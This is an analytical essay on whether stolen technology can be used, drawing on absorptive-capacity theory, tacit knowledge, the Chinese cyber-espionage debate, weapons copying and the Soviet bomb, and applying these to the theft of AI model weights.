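# Can stolen technology be put to use? Absorptive capacity and the theft of AI model weights

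## Why might a thief fail to use what it has stolen?

Absorptive capacity is an organization's ability to recognize, take in and apply knowledge from outside, and it depends on what the organization already knows. Management scholars use the term mostly for firms that learn from competitors, suppliers and universities. It also applies to thieves, since a company or government that copies a rival's technical files still has to understand them and make something with them. In the 2010s, while American officials warned that China was stealing industrial and military data on a huge scale, some scholars argued for this reason that the thieves would gain little. Artificial intelligence raises the question again, because much of what makes an AI company valuable is stored on its computers. The most valuable files contain its models' weights, which are the numbers, set by training, that determine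 how a model responds to an input.

### Absorptive capacity

The standard account, Cohen and Levinthal's *Absorptive Capacity* (1990), defines absorptive capacity as a firm's ability to see the value of new outside information, assimilate it and "apply it to commercial ends". Their explanation starts with individuals, who remember new things by linking them to what they already know, so someone with little background can make few links. In one experiment they cite, students who already knew the programming language Pascal learned another, LISP, much more effectively than students who learned LISP first, in part because they better understood the concepts behind it.

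An organization needs more than clever individuals to use outside information. Someone has to notice the information and explain it to the department that can use it, in terms its staff understand, and the staff need enough background to follow. It also helps if people know who knows what. Cohen and Levinthal doubt that a firm can quickly buy all this by hiring staff or consultants, because much of what newcomers lack is knowledge specific to the firm, such as its routines and unusual requirements.

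Their main claim concerns research and development (R&D), which on their account does two jobs. It produces new knowledge, and it also builds the firm's capacity to use other people's. In simplified form, their model of what a firm knows is

K = R + γ × (F + U)

where R is knowledge from the firm's own research, F is what leaks out of its competitors, U is what universities and other outsiders produce, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, is the share of outside knowledge that the firm can use. The important feature is that γ itself rises with R. Theft is one way of making F larger, but a firm whose γ is close to zero gains almost nothing from it, however much it steals. How strongly γ depends on R varies with the knowledge in question. A firm's own research matters more where the outside knowledge is complex, where the field moves fast and builds on its own earlier findings, and where little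 of the knowledge is explicit. Cohen and Levinthal also allow for an extreme case, in which anybody can take in the outside knowledge without special expertise. A firm's own research then makes no difference to its ability to copy.

They tested the model on 1,719 business units of 318 American manufacturing firms, with spending figures from 1975 to 1977. If absorbing knowledge takes preparation, firms should do more research where useful outside knowledge is plentiful but hard to take in. They treated knowledge from the basic sciences as harder to take in than knowledge from the applied sciences, because it is less closely aimed at a firm's needs. When a basic science was rated one point more relevant on a seven-point scale, R&D as a share of sales tended to be about 0.19 percentage points higher. For an applied science, it tended to be slightly lower. This evidence is indirect, because the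 study measured research spending rather than absorptive capacity itself, and the firms were learning from ordinary leaks and publications rather than from theft. It gives some reason to think that companies behave as if copying needs preparation, but it doesn't show how much preparation a particular theft would need.

A firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field may never get back into it, because it can no longer tell which new developments matter and because catching up gets more expensive each year. Cohen and Levinthal call this "lockout". If they are right, organizations that have fallen well behind, which have the strongest motive to steal, may be among the least able to use what they take.

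### Tacit and codified knowledge

Outside knowledge is also hard to absorb because some of it was never written down. In *Tacit Knowing*, the classic treatment of the subject, the chemist turned philosopher Michael Polanyi (1962) begins with the remark that "There are things that we know but cannot tell." A cyclist can keep their balance without being able to explain how, even while holding a false theory of it. Polanyi argues that a skilled person relies on many small details while attending to the whole, and that attending to the details themselves spoils the performance. Recognition works the same way. Medical students learn to diagnose at the bedside, even though their textbooks list the symptoms. Polanyi also gives the example of Klaus Fuchs, the physicist who passed atomic secrets to the Soviet Union. Fuchs hesitated over photographs of a suspected accomplice and recognized the man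 only after seeing a film of him walking.

Teaching does not remove the difficulty, because any instruction leaves a gap that the pupil has to close by their own effort. This is why apprenticeship is valuable. Gulick's *Glossary of Polanyi's Terminology* quotes Polanyi's observation that an apprentice who watches a master picks up even rules "which are not explicitly known to the master himself". Polanyi, who had worked on industrial patents, thought this was as true of factories as of crafts. Beira's *Michael Polanyi and Technology* (2026) cites a passage on the "unspecifiable know-how" that goes into making cloth and steel.

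Tacit knowledge is skill and judgment that people have but have not written down, and often cannot. Codified knowledge is in a form that others can copy, such as drawings, documents, code or data. The sociologists Graham Spinardi and Donald MacKenzie, whose definitions appear in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*, say that people can store and transfer codified knowledge "by impersonal means", for instance in computer files, but cannot effectively do so with tacit knowledge. Someone who breaks into a computer network has only impersonal means, and so cannot effectively acquire the tacit knowledge.

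Kimble's *Knowledge management, codification and tacit knowledge* explains that Polanyi thought even a map or a formula means nothing without a reader's tacit ability to make sense of it. The division of knowledge into separate tacit and explicit kinds owes more to the management scholar Ikujiro Nonaka. In *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness*, the economists Cowan, David and Foray (2000) question the whole notion of tacit knowledge, and Kimble quotes their verdict that it has become "unproductively amorphous". Their criticism is fair, at least where theft is concerned. The term can cover both knowledge that nobody can put into words and knowledge that nobody has bothered to write down, which are different obstacles for a thief. The second disappears as soon as somebody pays for the writing or the thief finds the right notebook. And if all knowledge is partly tacit,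 tacitness alone cannot explain why some stolen things work and others do not.

### Copying a laser

In *The TEA Set*, the sociologist Harry Collins (1974) studied how laboratories tried to copy a new gas laser, the TEA laser (for "transversely excited atmospheric"). Physicists wanted to run gas lasers at higher pressure to get more power, but at high pressure an electric current tends to jump through the gas in a single arc instead of spreading evenly. The TEA laser avoided this by using pulses too short for an arc to form and sending them across the tube instead of along it. A Canadian defence laboratory had one working in 1968 and kept it secret until 1970. In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, interviewed their staff, and later visited the North American laboratories that had helped them. The laser cost only £500 to £2,000,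 and anyone who had already built the simpler version could make another in a few days.

Yet nobody Collins spoke to had managed it from written sources alone, though several had tried. Those sources included preprints and internal reports as well as journal articles. Secrecy was part of the reason. A member of the Canadian laboratory said that what one publishes is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it", and some laboratories answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing more.

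But the builders also left things out because they did not know these mattered. One laser's success depended on the inductance of its transformer (roughly, how strongly it resists changes in current), which people at the time thought insignificant. A Canadian physicist spotted its importance only from past experience. The source laboratory also handed over equations for the shape of the electrodes and left the impression that they had to be machined very precisely, which one laboratory found impossible. But another British group filed its electrodes roughly to shape from templates, an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. A further British group built what looked to them like an exact copy of a working laser, could not make it run or see why, and gave up. Even one of the developers of the more advanced version admitted to having four theories of how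 it worked, all contradicting each other.

The laboratories that succeeded learned through personal contact, by visits, telephone calls and, in four of the twelve transfers Collins traced, a period in which someone from one laboratory worked at the other. A group would visit, try to build the laser, fail, and then call or visit again. Every laboratory that passed on the skill had built a working laser, and Collins heard of two failed attempts to learn from people who "had all the particulars" but had never built one. The number of visits a laboratory needed depended partly on the expertise it already had, much as Cohen and Levinthal's later work would predict.

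A thief may do better than the readers of those journals, since a stolen archive can include test logs and private correspondence. But unless it has recruited an insider, the thief cannot ask the owner's staff for help when the copy fails.

This case may overstate the difficulty, because Collins chose it for showing the effect clearly. The field was new, the work was done by hand, and few of the physicists had learned the relevant skills in their training. The laboratories did learn to build lasers, and the trouble with electrodes delayed the work by perhaps six months and cost perhaps £2,000. On the more advanced design, one British laboratory and one French one had been no more than half a year behind the Canadians. Written accounts also improved, and a later article gave scale drawings, part numbers and instructions for making the cutting tool. Even so, an American laboratory that set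 out to follow the article began by telephoning its authors to check that the tolerances were right.

### Acquire, absorb, apply

A thief of technology must acquire the right information, absorb it, and apply it to its own ends. The political scientist Jon Lindsay has used these three steps to analyse Chinese cyber espionage. To see how each can go wrong, suppose a cutlery firm breaks into the network of a rival that makes unusually tough ceramic knives.

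The firm fails to acquire the technology if it steals thousands of drawings but misses the one file it needs, the schedule of kiln temperatures, which the rival keeps on a machine on the factory floor. It fails to absorb the technology if it gets the schedule and follows it but the blades crack, because the temperatures are readings from a sensor beside the kiln door and everyone at the rival knows to add forty degrees. Even if its engineers work this out after a year of broken blades and make a good knife, the firm may be unable to apply what it has learned profitably, because its knife costs three times as much to make as the rival's and the rival is just bringing out a better one.

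### What a thief could take from an AI company

A language model is in effect a very large mathematical function. A computer turns the user's text into numbers, combines them with the model's weights in a long series of multiplications and additions, and calculates a probability for each possible next fragment of text. It picks one fragment, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Running a trained model this way is called inference, and it does not change the weights.

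Training is the process that finds the weights. They start out random. The model predicts the next fragment of some existing text, a program measures the error, and then it adjusts every weight a little:

new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the error

The slope is the rate at which the error grows as that weight increases, so each adjustment moves the weight in the direction that reduces the error. Developers repeat this over trillions of fragments, and in later stages of training they reward the model for useful answers and correct solutions. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, occupies thousands of accelerators (chips built for AI arithmetic) for weeks or months. The resulting weights are stored in a file, and a trillion of them at one byte each take up a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

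Besides the weights, a thief might want the company's algorithmic insights, which are ideas that make a model better or cheaper to train and that an engineer can state briefly. One example, which has long been public, is to divide a model into many parts and use only a few of them for each fragment of text. Training know-how is much broader. It is the accumulated recipes, code, failed experiments and judgment that a company needs to train a frontier model, including which data to throw out and what to do when a training run begins to go wrong after a good month. Some of this is in documents and code, and some is in people's heads.

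Weights fit awkwardly into Polanyi's scheme. They hold abilities that no person can fully spell out, since even a model's developers cannot say what most of the numbers do, yet anyone with access can copy them exactly. In most industries, a hacker can steal the instructions for making a product but not the product itself. The drawings of a jet engine can be copied over a network, but the engine cannot. A thief who copies weights has the finished product, which takes much less expertise to use than instructions do. Cohen and Levinthal expect an innovation that is fully built into equipment to spread faster than one that requires expertise from its adopters. Collins describes a British laboratory that failed to build a TEA laser and then bought one from a manufacturer. The laboratory had a working laser without ever solving the problem of the electrodes, though it was presumably no better able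 to design the next one.

A copied set of weights is identical to the original and, with suitable software and enough chips, will do what the original does. But the weights don't come with those chips or with instructions for training a successor, and the company they were stolen from will meanwhile be developing one. Is the thief then more like the laboratory that bought a laser, or the laboratories that tried to build one from journal articles? Does the answer change if the thief takes the company's insights or know-how instead of the weights?

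## What did skeptics of the Chinese cyber threat say about stolen data?

In March 2013 Tom Donilon, President Obama's national security adviser, publicly demanded that China stop stealing business secrets and technology "through cyber intrusions emanating from China on an unprecedented scale", according to The Diplomat (2015). Keith Alexander, a director of the National Security Agency (NSA), worried that cyber espionage could lead to "the greatest transfer of wealth in history", and the security analyst Richard Clarke warned that the United States could see all of its research and development "stolen by the Chinese", according to The Washington Post. To call the theft a transfer is to assume that China gains what American companies lose. By that reasoning, if hackers copy the files behind a billion-dollar research program, China gains something worth about a billion dollars.

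Jon Lindsay attacked this assumption in *The Impact of China on Cybersecurity: Fiction and Friction* (2015). In a policy brief drawn from the article, *Exaggerating the Chinese Cyber Threat*, Lindsay accepted that there was strong evidence of aggressive Chinese hacking campaigns against Western interests. But Lindsay considered it an exaggeration to fear that the United States would lose its competitive advantage and suffer "death by a thousand cuts through industrial espionage".

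### Why stolen data might go to waste

Lindsay does not set the argument out in numbered steps, but it amounts to roughly this:

1. Stolen data helps China compete only if Chinese organizations turn it into better products or weapons.
2. To do that, they have to find the useful files, get them to people who can use them, and understand them well enough to act on them.
3. Chinese hackers steal more than Chinese analysts can make sense of.
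4. Chinese institutions are compartmentalized, which keeps useful files from the people who need them.
5. Chinese industry has trouble absorbing foreign technology even when it gets it legally, and the trouble is worst with the most advanced products.
6. So China wastes much of what it steals, and the fear that theft will cost the United States its competitive advantage is exaggerated.

The third premise concerns information overload. Lindsay writes of "petabytes of stolen data". If the average stolen document is one megabyte, a petabyte (a million gigabytes) holds a billion documents, and an analyst who read 200 every working day would need about 20,000 years to finish. Nobody would try to read them all, so the premise depends on how well the thieves can search and on whether they knew what they wanted before they broke in.

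The evidence for the fourth premise, about compartments, is plentiful but mostly concerns something else. Lindsay, Tai Ming Cheung and Derek Reveron, in The National Interest's *Will China and America Clash in Cyberspace?*, describe Chinese government as "bureaucratically fragmented and hyper-competitive by nature". *China and Cybersecurity* (2012), a report on workshops that the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation (IGCC) helped to run, reports that the leadership disbanded its senior group on network security in 2008 and revived it in 2009, but that by 2012 there was no public record that it had met since. It also reports that each of the main security agencies ran its own scheme for certifying computer products, and that some companies responded by going without certification.

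These are failures in protecting China's own networks. Government agencies that cannot agree on a product standard may still be able to deliver a stolen file to the design institute that asked for it. The workshop report also notes that military, intelligence and militia bodies were not putting their ideas about information warfare into practice in any integrated way. This is more relevant to espionage, but it does not show where the stolen files went, and the people who know are unlikely to publish it.

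The argument depends mostly on the fifth premise. If Chinese firms struggle with technology that they have bought, they should struggle more with technology that they have stolen, since a buyer usually gets help. Cheung, Lucyshyn and Rigilano (2019), in *The Role of Technology Transfers in China's Defense Technological and Industrial Development*, describe the "know-how" contracts that Japanese and South Korean firms signed while their countries were catching up with the West. These gave the firms access to factories and exchanges of staff as well as blueprints, where a hacker would have got only the blueprints. The paper describes even China's purchase of the Spey jet engine from Britain as "painstaking and at times baffling". The comparison is weakened by the fact that sellers tend to keep back their best technology, so a thief, despite getting no help, may get files that no seller would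 have parted with.

Lindsay expected absorption to be hardest at the top of the value chain, where products are most sophisticated. The policy brief gives the example of advanced fighter aircraft, a field that the United States dominated. If this is right, the secrets that Americans would most hate to lose are also the hardest for a thief to use. The argument would then be weaker for less sophisticated products. Lindsay's article allows for this by calling China's ability to absorb stolen data "questionable", especially at the most competitive end, rather than nonexistent.

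The cyber policy scholar Greg Austin, whose own book on China had appeared the year before, wrote of Lindsay in The Diplomat's *What the US Gets Wrong About Chinese Cyberespionage* (2015), "I can only support his conclusions."

### From stolen file to finished product

Lindsay and Cheung's (2015) book chapter, *From Exploitation to Innovation*, gives the fuller account of how stolen data loses its value. They divide the path from theft to use into illicit acquisition, institutional absorption and competitive application, the steps at which the cutlery firm in the previous section failed. They argue that espionage leads to innovation only if a complex network of government and industrial organizations processes the data and someone then uses the result to outperform a competitor. Inefficiency at any step reduces the value of the theft.

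At the acquisition step, the thief may take so many files that the useful ones are lost among them. Lindsay also calls Chinese hackers' tradecraft "erratic" in his policy brief. Absorption can fail for technical reasons, or because the agency that stole the data and the factory that could use it do not work together. Even a firm that fully understands the stolen data may lose out to rivals with better suppliers.

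Losses at successive steps multiply. Suppose that hackers obtain half of what a factory needs, its engineers can use half of that, and competition wipes out half of the remaining advantage. The thief is left with an eighth of the owner's advantage, although no single step went especially badly. These numbers are only an illustration, and they may overstate what the thief keeps, because half of the information needed to make a product is often worth much less than half as much as the whole. When a stolen item needs no absorption, one of the steps disappears and the thief keeps much more of the value.

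Lindsay and Cheung add that relying too heavily on espionage "may become an impediment" to China's hopes of becoming a leading industrial power. Pu (2015) reviews Lindsay's article in *Article Review 38* and reports its similar argument that copying American technology will not by itself make China a technological powerhouse, and may leave it more dependent on foreigners. Cohen and Levinthal's model suggests one way this could happen, since a firm that cuts its own research because it can steal the results will save money now but find later thefts harder to use. It will also have practiced following rather than leading, which will be of little use once it has caught up with its competitors.

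Copying is also a way to learn, which is a good reason to doubt that espionage holds a country back. Cheung and his coauthors regard reverse engineering (taking a product apart to work out how to make it) as a critical skill for countries that are catching up. They credit the rise of Japan and South Korea largely to policies of absorbing foreign technology and combining it with their own. China's science plan for 2006 to 2020 had the same aim, and counted absorbing and upgrading imported technology as a form of "indigenous innovation". Whether espionage holds a country back seems to depend on whether it replaces the country's own research or contributes to it. Lindsay and Cheung say only that too much reliance on espionage *may* do harm, and their argument doesn't support a much stronger claim.

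### Brenner's objection

The sharpest reply came from Joel Brenner, a former NSA inspector general who later served as US National Counterintelligence Executive. In *Response to Jon Lindsay*, Brenner (2015) complained that Lindsay had looked mainly at conflict between militaries, where the United States did have the advantage, and had then drawn conclusions about civilian companies, which were much easier to steal from and had no legal right to retaliate.

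Brenner conceded nearly all of the skeptics' argument about absorption, agreeing that using stolen intellectual property takes "know-how as well as a recipe" and that a theft does not necessarily cost the victim any profit or market share. For example, Brenner wrote that China "still cannot produce a jet engine", despite having plenty of American and Russian ones to study, because it had not mastered the fabrication process. (This was too strong, since Chinese factories already made some military jet engines, but China was still buying Russian ones for many of its fighters.) But Brenner called it a non sequitur to conclude that theft is no significant problem for many of its victims, and gave counterexamples. China had "no difficulty" using stolen data from oil and gas exploration or from materials testing. Chinese intruders had stolen companies' negotiating strategies "to good effect". In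 solar power, thieves had absorbed the secrets and broken into Western markets.

Brenner gives little evidence for these examples. On the negotiating strategies, Brenner says only that more than a few companies could testify but won't. That is plausible, since few companies would want to announce that the other side had read their negotiating instructions, but outsiders cannot check it. For solar power, Brenner cites a 2014 American indictment. To win a hacking case, prosecutors need to prove that the defendants took the files, not that anyone used them to make better or cheaper panels. China's success in solar panels could also have had other causes.

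*Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions* (Kao and Tadepalli, 2026) describes a better-documented case of the same sort. An employee who ran operations at a Chinese plant of Orbit Irrigation, an American sprinkler maker, gave the company's pricing strategy to a Chinese competitor, which used it to undercut Orbit. The source was an insider, but the information would have been just as easy to use if a hacker had stolen it, because any sprinkler company could understand it.

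Brenner also disputed how much theft there was. Lindsay had wondered whether the rise in reported intrusions since 2010 was partly due to security firms trying to win business. Brenner replied that virtually every private-sector lawyer and consultant he knew in the field thought the public record understated the problem, because companies that admit to a breach risk lawsuits and a lower share price. Brenner is probably right about the incentives, but underreporting does not obviously weaken Lindsay's argument. If China has stolen much more than anyone has reported, and its visible successes are the same, then it has gained less from each theft, unless the successes were concentrated among the unreported thefts.

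*International Security*, which had published Lindsay's article, printed a slightly revised version of Brenner's letter in its summer 2015 issue, together with a reply from Lindsay. Brenner thought that some accounts of the losses were hyperbolic and that nobody had measured them persuasively, but that the problem was "real and substantial". Lindsay wrote in the May 2015 policy brief that the costs of cyber espionage and harassment "pale beside the mutual benefits" of a globalized economy. Both can be true, since a loss that is small next to all trade between the United States and China could still ruin a particular manufacturer. Lindsay also granted part of Brenner's point about negotiations, but applied it to the United States, writing in the brief that American cyber espionage can indirectly help American firms, for example in government trade negotiations.

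The disagreement over absorption is narrower than its tone suggests. Most of it arises because Brenner and Lindsay were generalizing from different kinds of stolen information, and these differ in what a thief needs in order to use them. A negotiating position is useful to whoever reads it, at least until the deal closes. The cutlery firm would not have needed a kiln to use a rival's stolen bid for a supermarket contract. Exploration data takes expertise to interpret, but an oil company already has that absorptive capacity because it employs geologists. Similarly, materials tests save an experienced laboratory from running the tests again. But to use the design of a jet engine, a firm must be able to make parts it has never made, and the files contain little of the skill for that.

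Kao and Tadepalli's statistics are loosely consistent with this account. They find that victims lose the most revenue in industries that spend relatively little on research, which they take to have established technology. Cohen and Levinthal would expect copying to need less preparation there than in a fast-moving field. But the finding measures the victims' losses, so it is only indirect evidence of how easily the thieves learned.

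### What would count against the skeptics?

Skeptics argue that Chinese cyber espionage yields little usable capability because stolen data is hard to absorb. They also tend to claim that there is too much data to analyze and to predict that China will stay behind. People often defend or attack these three claims together, although each could be true or false independently and the evidence for each is different.

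To test the claim that theft yields little, one would compare what the thief achieved with what it would have achieved without stealing, in years or money saved. Cheung and his coauthors cite a rare estimate of this kind, a 1985 CIA assessment of the Soviet Union based on classified Soviet documents. The CIA judged that Western technology had benefited more than 5,000 Soviet military research projects a year in the early 1980s, and that stolen technology could shorten a project by up to two years if it was well advanced and by up to five if it was at an early stage. These are upper limits from an agency with reason to take the threat seriously, but even two years would matter in an arms race.

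*Chinese Cyber Espionage* (Ellis 2015), a master's thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, was an early attempt to work out how much credit hacking deserves for China's military modernization. Ellis used public sources to study 21 modernized Chinese weapons and other military platforms, and judged that four probably came from cyber espionage alone, ten from other means such as purchases, reverse engineering and traditional spying, and seven from a mixture. The thesis concludes that hacking complements China's other ways of acquiring technology and is not the main driver of its military modernization. This is a useful corrective to the official reports Ellis was answering, which tended to assume that hacking was the main driver. But the count is little help in judging how much the stolen technology contributed, because a stolen file might have saved one of the seven mixed projects a week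 or a decade.

The victim's losses also can't be used to measure the thief's gains. Kao and Tadepalli collected 164 publicly disclosed incidents of espionage against American firms, by insiders as well as hackers, with China as the beneficiary in 80% of them. When the theft succeeded, the victim's revenue and research spending both fell by about 40% within five years. They found no such fall after failed attempts, which is good evidence that the theft itself did the damage. Yet they found no sign that China had gained a larger share of world exports in the affected industries, and global exports in those industries fell by about 10% over ten years. If these results hold, a great deal of wealth disappeared, but much of it may never have been transferred, contrary to Alexander's phrase. The trade figures are less reliable than those for firms, as Kao and Tadepalli acknowledge, because Chinese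 exports were rising even in industries where the espionage had failed. Export figures would also leave out any gains from sales within China or from weapons built for the Chinese military.

The prediction that China will stay behind has to be tested separately, by comparing Chinese products with the best in the world. The result may have little to do with theft. The Soviet Union saved years through espionage and its defense industry still fell further behind, and a country could catch up through its own research while getting almost nothing from its spies. *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, a later article by Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli, links the prediction to the claim about theft by arguing that modern weapons have become too complex to imitate easily. Chinese progress after 2015 is therefore evidence against the prediction, but it is evidence against the claim about theft only if stolen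 data contributed to that progress. By 2019 Cheung, who had written the skeptical chapter with Lindsay, was naming foreign technology and the Chinese defense industry's "improving ability to absorb" it as the biggest factors in that industry's revival. He and his coauthors included technology obtained through imports and joint projects as well as espionage.

China's lag may also matter less than it sounds. Pu objected that China could take an asymmetrical approach and pose problems for the United States without matching it. A stolen fighter design that doesn't help China build a rival aircraft might still help an air defense crew shoot the original down.

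The claim that the volume of data defeats analysis is the most likely of the three to go out of date, because it depends on the search tools available. It would fail if a thief could reliably find the few useful files in a large haul within a reasonable time. Better software, including AI that reads the documents, could make that possible, and so could hackers who knew beforehand which files to take. Donilon's complaint of "targeted" theft suggests that some did. War on the Rocks reports that Chinese organizations still have trouble combining data from different sources but are making progress. The claim also never applied to model weights, because a thief can run them without having to read through them first, as he would with engineers' email.

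## How far do stolen designs help a country build the product?

A country that steals the design of a fighter aircraft still has to build the aircraft. The Gillis make the fullest argument that the design helps less than people expect in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (*International Security*, winter 2018/19). They challenge an old idea about rising powers, the "advantage of backwardness", which holds that latecomers can catch up cheaply by copying what the leaders paid to invent and avoiding the leaders' mistakes. The Gillis think this was roughly true of weapons in 1900, but that most of the advantage has gone because weapons have become so complex.

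### Why complex weapons are hard to copy

A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. Every component has to work with the others at speeds and temperatures that few other machines endure. Suppose each one has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a flaw serious enough to ground the aircraft. An aircraft with 500 components would then be free of such flaws 99.5% of the time, but one with 300,000 components would be free of them only about 5% of the time. Designers include backups, so this example overstates the risk, but it shows how an imitator can get nearly everything right and still have an aircraft that doesn't work.

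The flaws can be tiny. On the F-117, an early American stealth aircraft, three screw heads that stuck out by less than an eighth of an inch made it visible to radar. In an interview with The Diplomat's Franz-Stefan Gady, Mauro Gilli gave other examples, such as engine cooling holes of slightly the wrong diameter, or too much chloroform in the water that workers use to rinse new welds. Stolen drawings may not mention the rinsing water. Gilli also said that stolen designs may be out of date or may not explain how to fit the parts together.

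No single person at the company that owns the design knows all this either. About fifty engineers designed the F-117, and more than 6,000 worked on the F-35, a later stealth fighter. A spy agency that recruits one of them gets only a fraction of what the whole team knows. Even the owner can lose such knowledge. When the United States tried to make more of the nuclear warhead material code-named Fogbank, it had few records of the process and almost all the experienced staff had left. It took ten years and more than $90 million to succeed.

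The imitator also needs suitable factories, which have become more specialized. During the First World War, Rolls-Royce, then a car maker, was delivering a reliable aircraft engine within a year of starting. Today's military engines require machine tools more precise than any commercial company needs. The Gillis also describe how the Soviet Union learned from John Walker's spy ring how the US Navy made its quiet submarine propellers, but could not make them because its milling machines were not accurate enough. It overcame this in the early 1980s by buying better machines from a subsidiary of Toshiba, in breach of Western export controls. Though a thief can sometimes buy the equipment it lacks, decades of experience in building submarines are much harder to buy.

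The argument is weakest for software, because someone who copies source code has the component itself, although flight software written for one aircraft may be useless in another. The Gillis also claim less than their title might suggest. They conclude that China cannot catch up at a fraction of the cost and in a fraction of the time, not that it is bound to fail. Mauro Gilli told Gady that having foreign designs is "much better" than not having them. A theft that took three years off a twenty-year project would be well worth committing, and it would be consistent with everything the Gillis say about complexity.

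### A battleship and a stealth fighter

The Gillis compare two attempts to catch up, about a century apart. In 1906 Britain's Royal Navy commissioned HMS *Dreadnought*, which had the firepower of two or three earlier battleships and made the rest of the world's fleets obsolete. Germany had been building modern warships for little more than a decade. The head of its navy, Admiral Tirpitz, had held back research on turbines and long-range guns because he feared costlier ships would lose him political support. Yet within three to five years Germany had comparable battleships. By 1911 German companies were making turbines as good as Britain's, and six inches of Krupp armor protected a ship about as well as eight inches of a British make. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, 2.3% of German shots hit their targets, compared with 2.45% of British shots.

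The second case is China's attempt to match the F-22, the stealth fighter that the US Air Force brought into service in 2005. The Gillis reject the theory that hacking and open trade make weapons easy to copy, and they chose China because, if the theory were right, it should have copied the F-22 easily. China's economy grew by 3,092% between 1991 and 2017, compared with 88% for Germany's between 1890 and 1916. Chinese hackers broke into Pentagon servers in 2007, 2009 and 2011 and took some fifty terabytes of data, including designs of American stealth fighters. China also obtained an F-117 that had crashed in Serbia in 1999, and Russian experts taught its workers to assemble a Russian fighter, the Su-27.

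The Gillis judged that it did not. China's fighter, the J-20, entered service in 2017 with small forward wings that make it easier to see on radar. It had stopgap engines because the engine China was developing for it was not ready and had exploded in a ground test in 2015. China had by then spent about $22 billion in five years on engines for combat aircraft. Some of this assessment rests on anonymous sources, and the Gillis had so little information about the J-20's radar and sensors that they inferred the quality of both from reported problems with its flight software. They also assessed the aircraft as it was in 2018, and China has improved it since.

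The two cases have bigger problems as evidence about theft. Germany had little access to British technology and made poor use of what it could get. Its shipyards knew about the all-big-gun battleship from 1903 but kept drawing obsolete designs until late 1905. Germany's success shows that catching up used to be easier, but the country seems to have relied mostly on its own steel, chemical and engineering firms rather than on British technology.

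The Gillis' cost comparison largely leaves out research and development, which is the cost a thief hopes to avoid. It uses the prices of individual aircraft, which they estimate from other sources at $100–120 million for a J-20 and about $143 million for an F-22. Those figures imply a saving of 16 to 30%, though their article says 14 to 20%.

The comparison of development times has a similar fault. Each aircraft took about twenty years from project start to entry into service, which the Gillis treat as a sign that copying saved China little. But China started with experience mainly in Soviet designs from the 1950s and 1960s. Matching the American pace from so far behind may have been a considerable achievement, and the stolen data may have made it possible. Nobody knows how long China would have taken without the data.

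### Does a copy have to be as good as the original?

Michael Horowitz, one of the scholars the Gillis criticize, had warned that military technology could become increasingly "lootable" as it drew more on the commercial sector. Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues (2019) continued the debate in *Correspondence*, published in *International Security*. Another critic, the security scholar Robert Farley, accepted much of the argument about stealth but doubted how far it extended. Farley pointed out in *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth*, published in The Diplomat, that many of the weapons that worry governments, such as cruise and ballistic missiles, are much easier to master. Many industrial countries can make them, and whether they do is largely a matter of choice. Farley also suspected that the legal arms trade spreads technology better than hacking does.

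Farley's other main objection was that the two cases are not alike, because *Dreadnought* mostly rearranged existing technologies, while stealth required new research. A better modern parallel might be precision-guided weapons, which also combine existing parts and which China seems to have mastered better than stealth. The Gillis replied in the first part of The Diplomat's *China’s Rise and Modern Military Technology* that *Dreadnought* was the most complex weapon of its day and used turbines and fire-control systems that were themselves new, while the F-22 refined technologies from earlier American aircraft. They added that their theory explains why copying has become harder over 150 years, and is not meant to explain why some weapons are harder to copy than others of the same period. This is a fair defense of their history, but it means the theory is little help in judging which of China's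 many thefts are likely to have been useful, since those all took place within a few decades.

Farley also noted that China, though behind the United States in stealth, was ahead of everyone else. The Gillis answered in the second part of their reply that coming second may mean "comparatively little". A stealth aircraft has to evade radar, and a small defect can be enough for radar to detect it. That is a good answer if the J-20 has to fight F-22s, but most countries have none. A fighter that would lose to the best American aircraft could still defeat older ones or shoot down the tankers that refuel them. The Gillis accept that electronic warfare, planning and clever tactics can make up for some technical inferiority, as Serbia showed in 1999.

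Gady raised a related objection with them, that an anti-ship missile costs at most a little over a million dollars, while the American aircraft carrier it might sink costs $13 billion. Mauro Gilli called this valid but replied that the United States can also force its rivals into expensive responses, as it did to the Soviet Union with the B-1 bomber. He added that China would hardly be building its own carriers and stealth fighters if it thought missiles were enough. This may explain China's ambitions, but it does not make the missiles harder to copy. The Gillis' argument applies best when a country wants to match a more advanced rival's most complex weapon, and theft can be useful for many lesser purposes.

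### The Soviet atomic bomb

In the 1940s, spies gave the Soviet Union a good description of a working nuclear weapon. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) discuss the Soviet bomb in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, while considering whether the world could forget how to make nuclear weapons. If written knowledge were enough to build one, the world could not forget, since much of that knowledge is public. Using the history of the weapons and interviews with nearly fifty current and retired staff of nuclear weapons laboratories, they argue that builders also need a great deal of tacit knowledge.

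Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, had the basic idea of an atomic bomb more than two years before it exploded one. In April 1943 the physicist Robert Serber gave new recruits there five lectures on what scientists then knew about such bombs. Plutonium caused much of the difficulty that followed. The historian Michael Aaron Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, explains that the original plan was to fire one piece of nuclear material into another, as in a gun. This works with uranium, but plutonium starts splitting too early and the bomb fails to explode. Los Alamos had to develop implosion instead, in which shaped explosives squeeze a plutonium core until it is dense enough for a chain reaction.

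MacKenzie (1996) reports in *Knowing Machines* that in June 1945 Klaus Fuchs gave a courier in Santa Fe a package for Soviet intelligence. It contained an attempt at a comprehensive description of the implosion bomb, with a detailed diagram. The Soviet designers could therefore avoid the gun design for plutonium, and after the American test that July they knew that implosion worked.

The stolen American bomb design did not give the Soviet Union any plutonium, or the industry to make it. According to Dennis, the Soviet Union had to build an entire nuclear industry, which took four years, slightly longer than the American wartime project. Soviet engineers had to work out for themselves processes and practices the Americans already had, including how to handle and shape plutonium. MacKenzie and Spinardi conclude that although the Soviet program set out to reproduce an American design, it was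 closer to reinvention than to simple copying.

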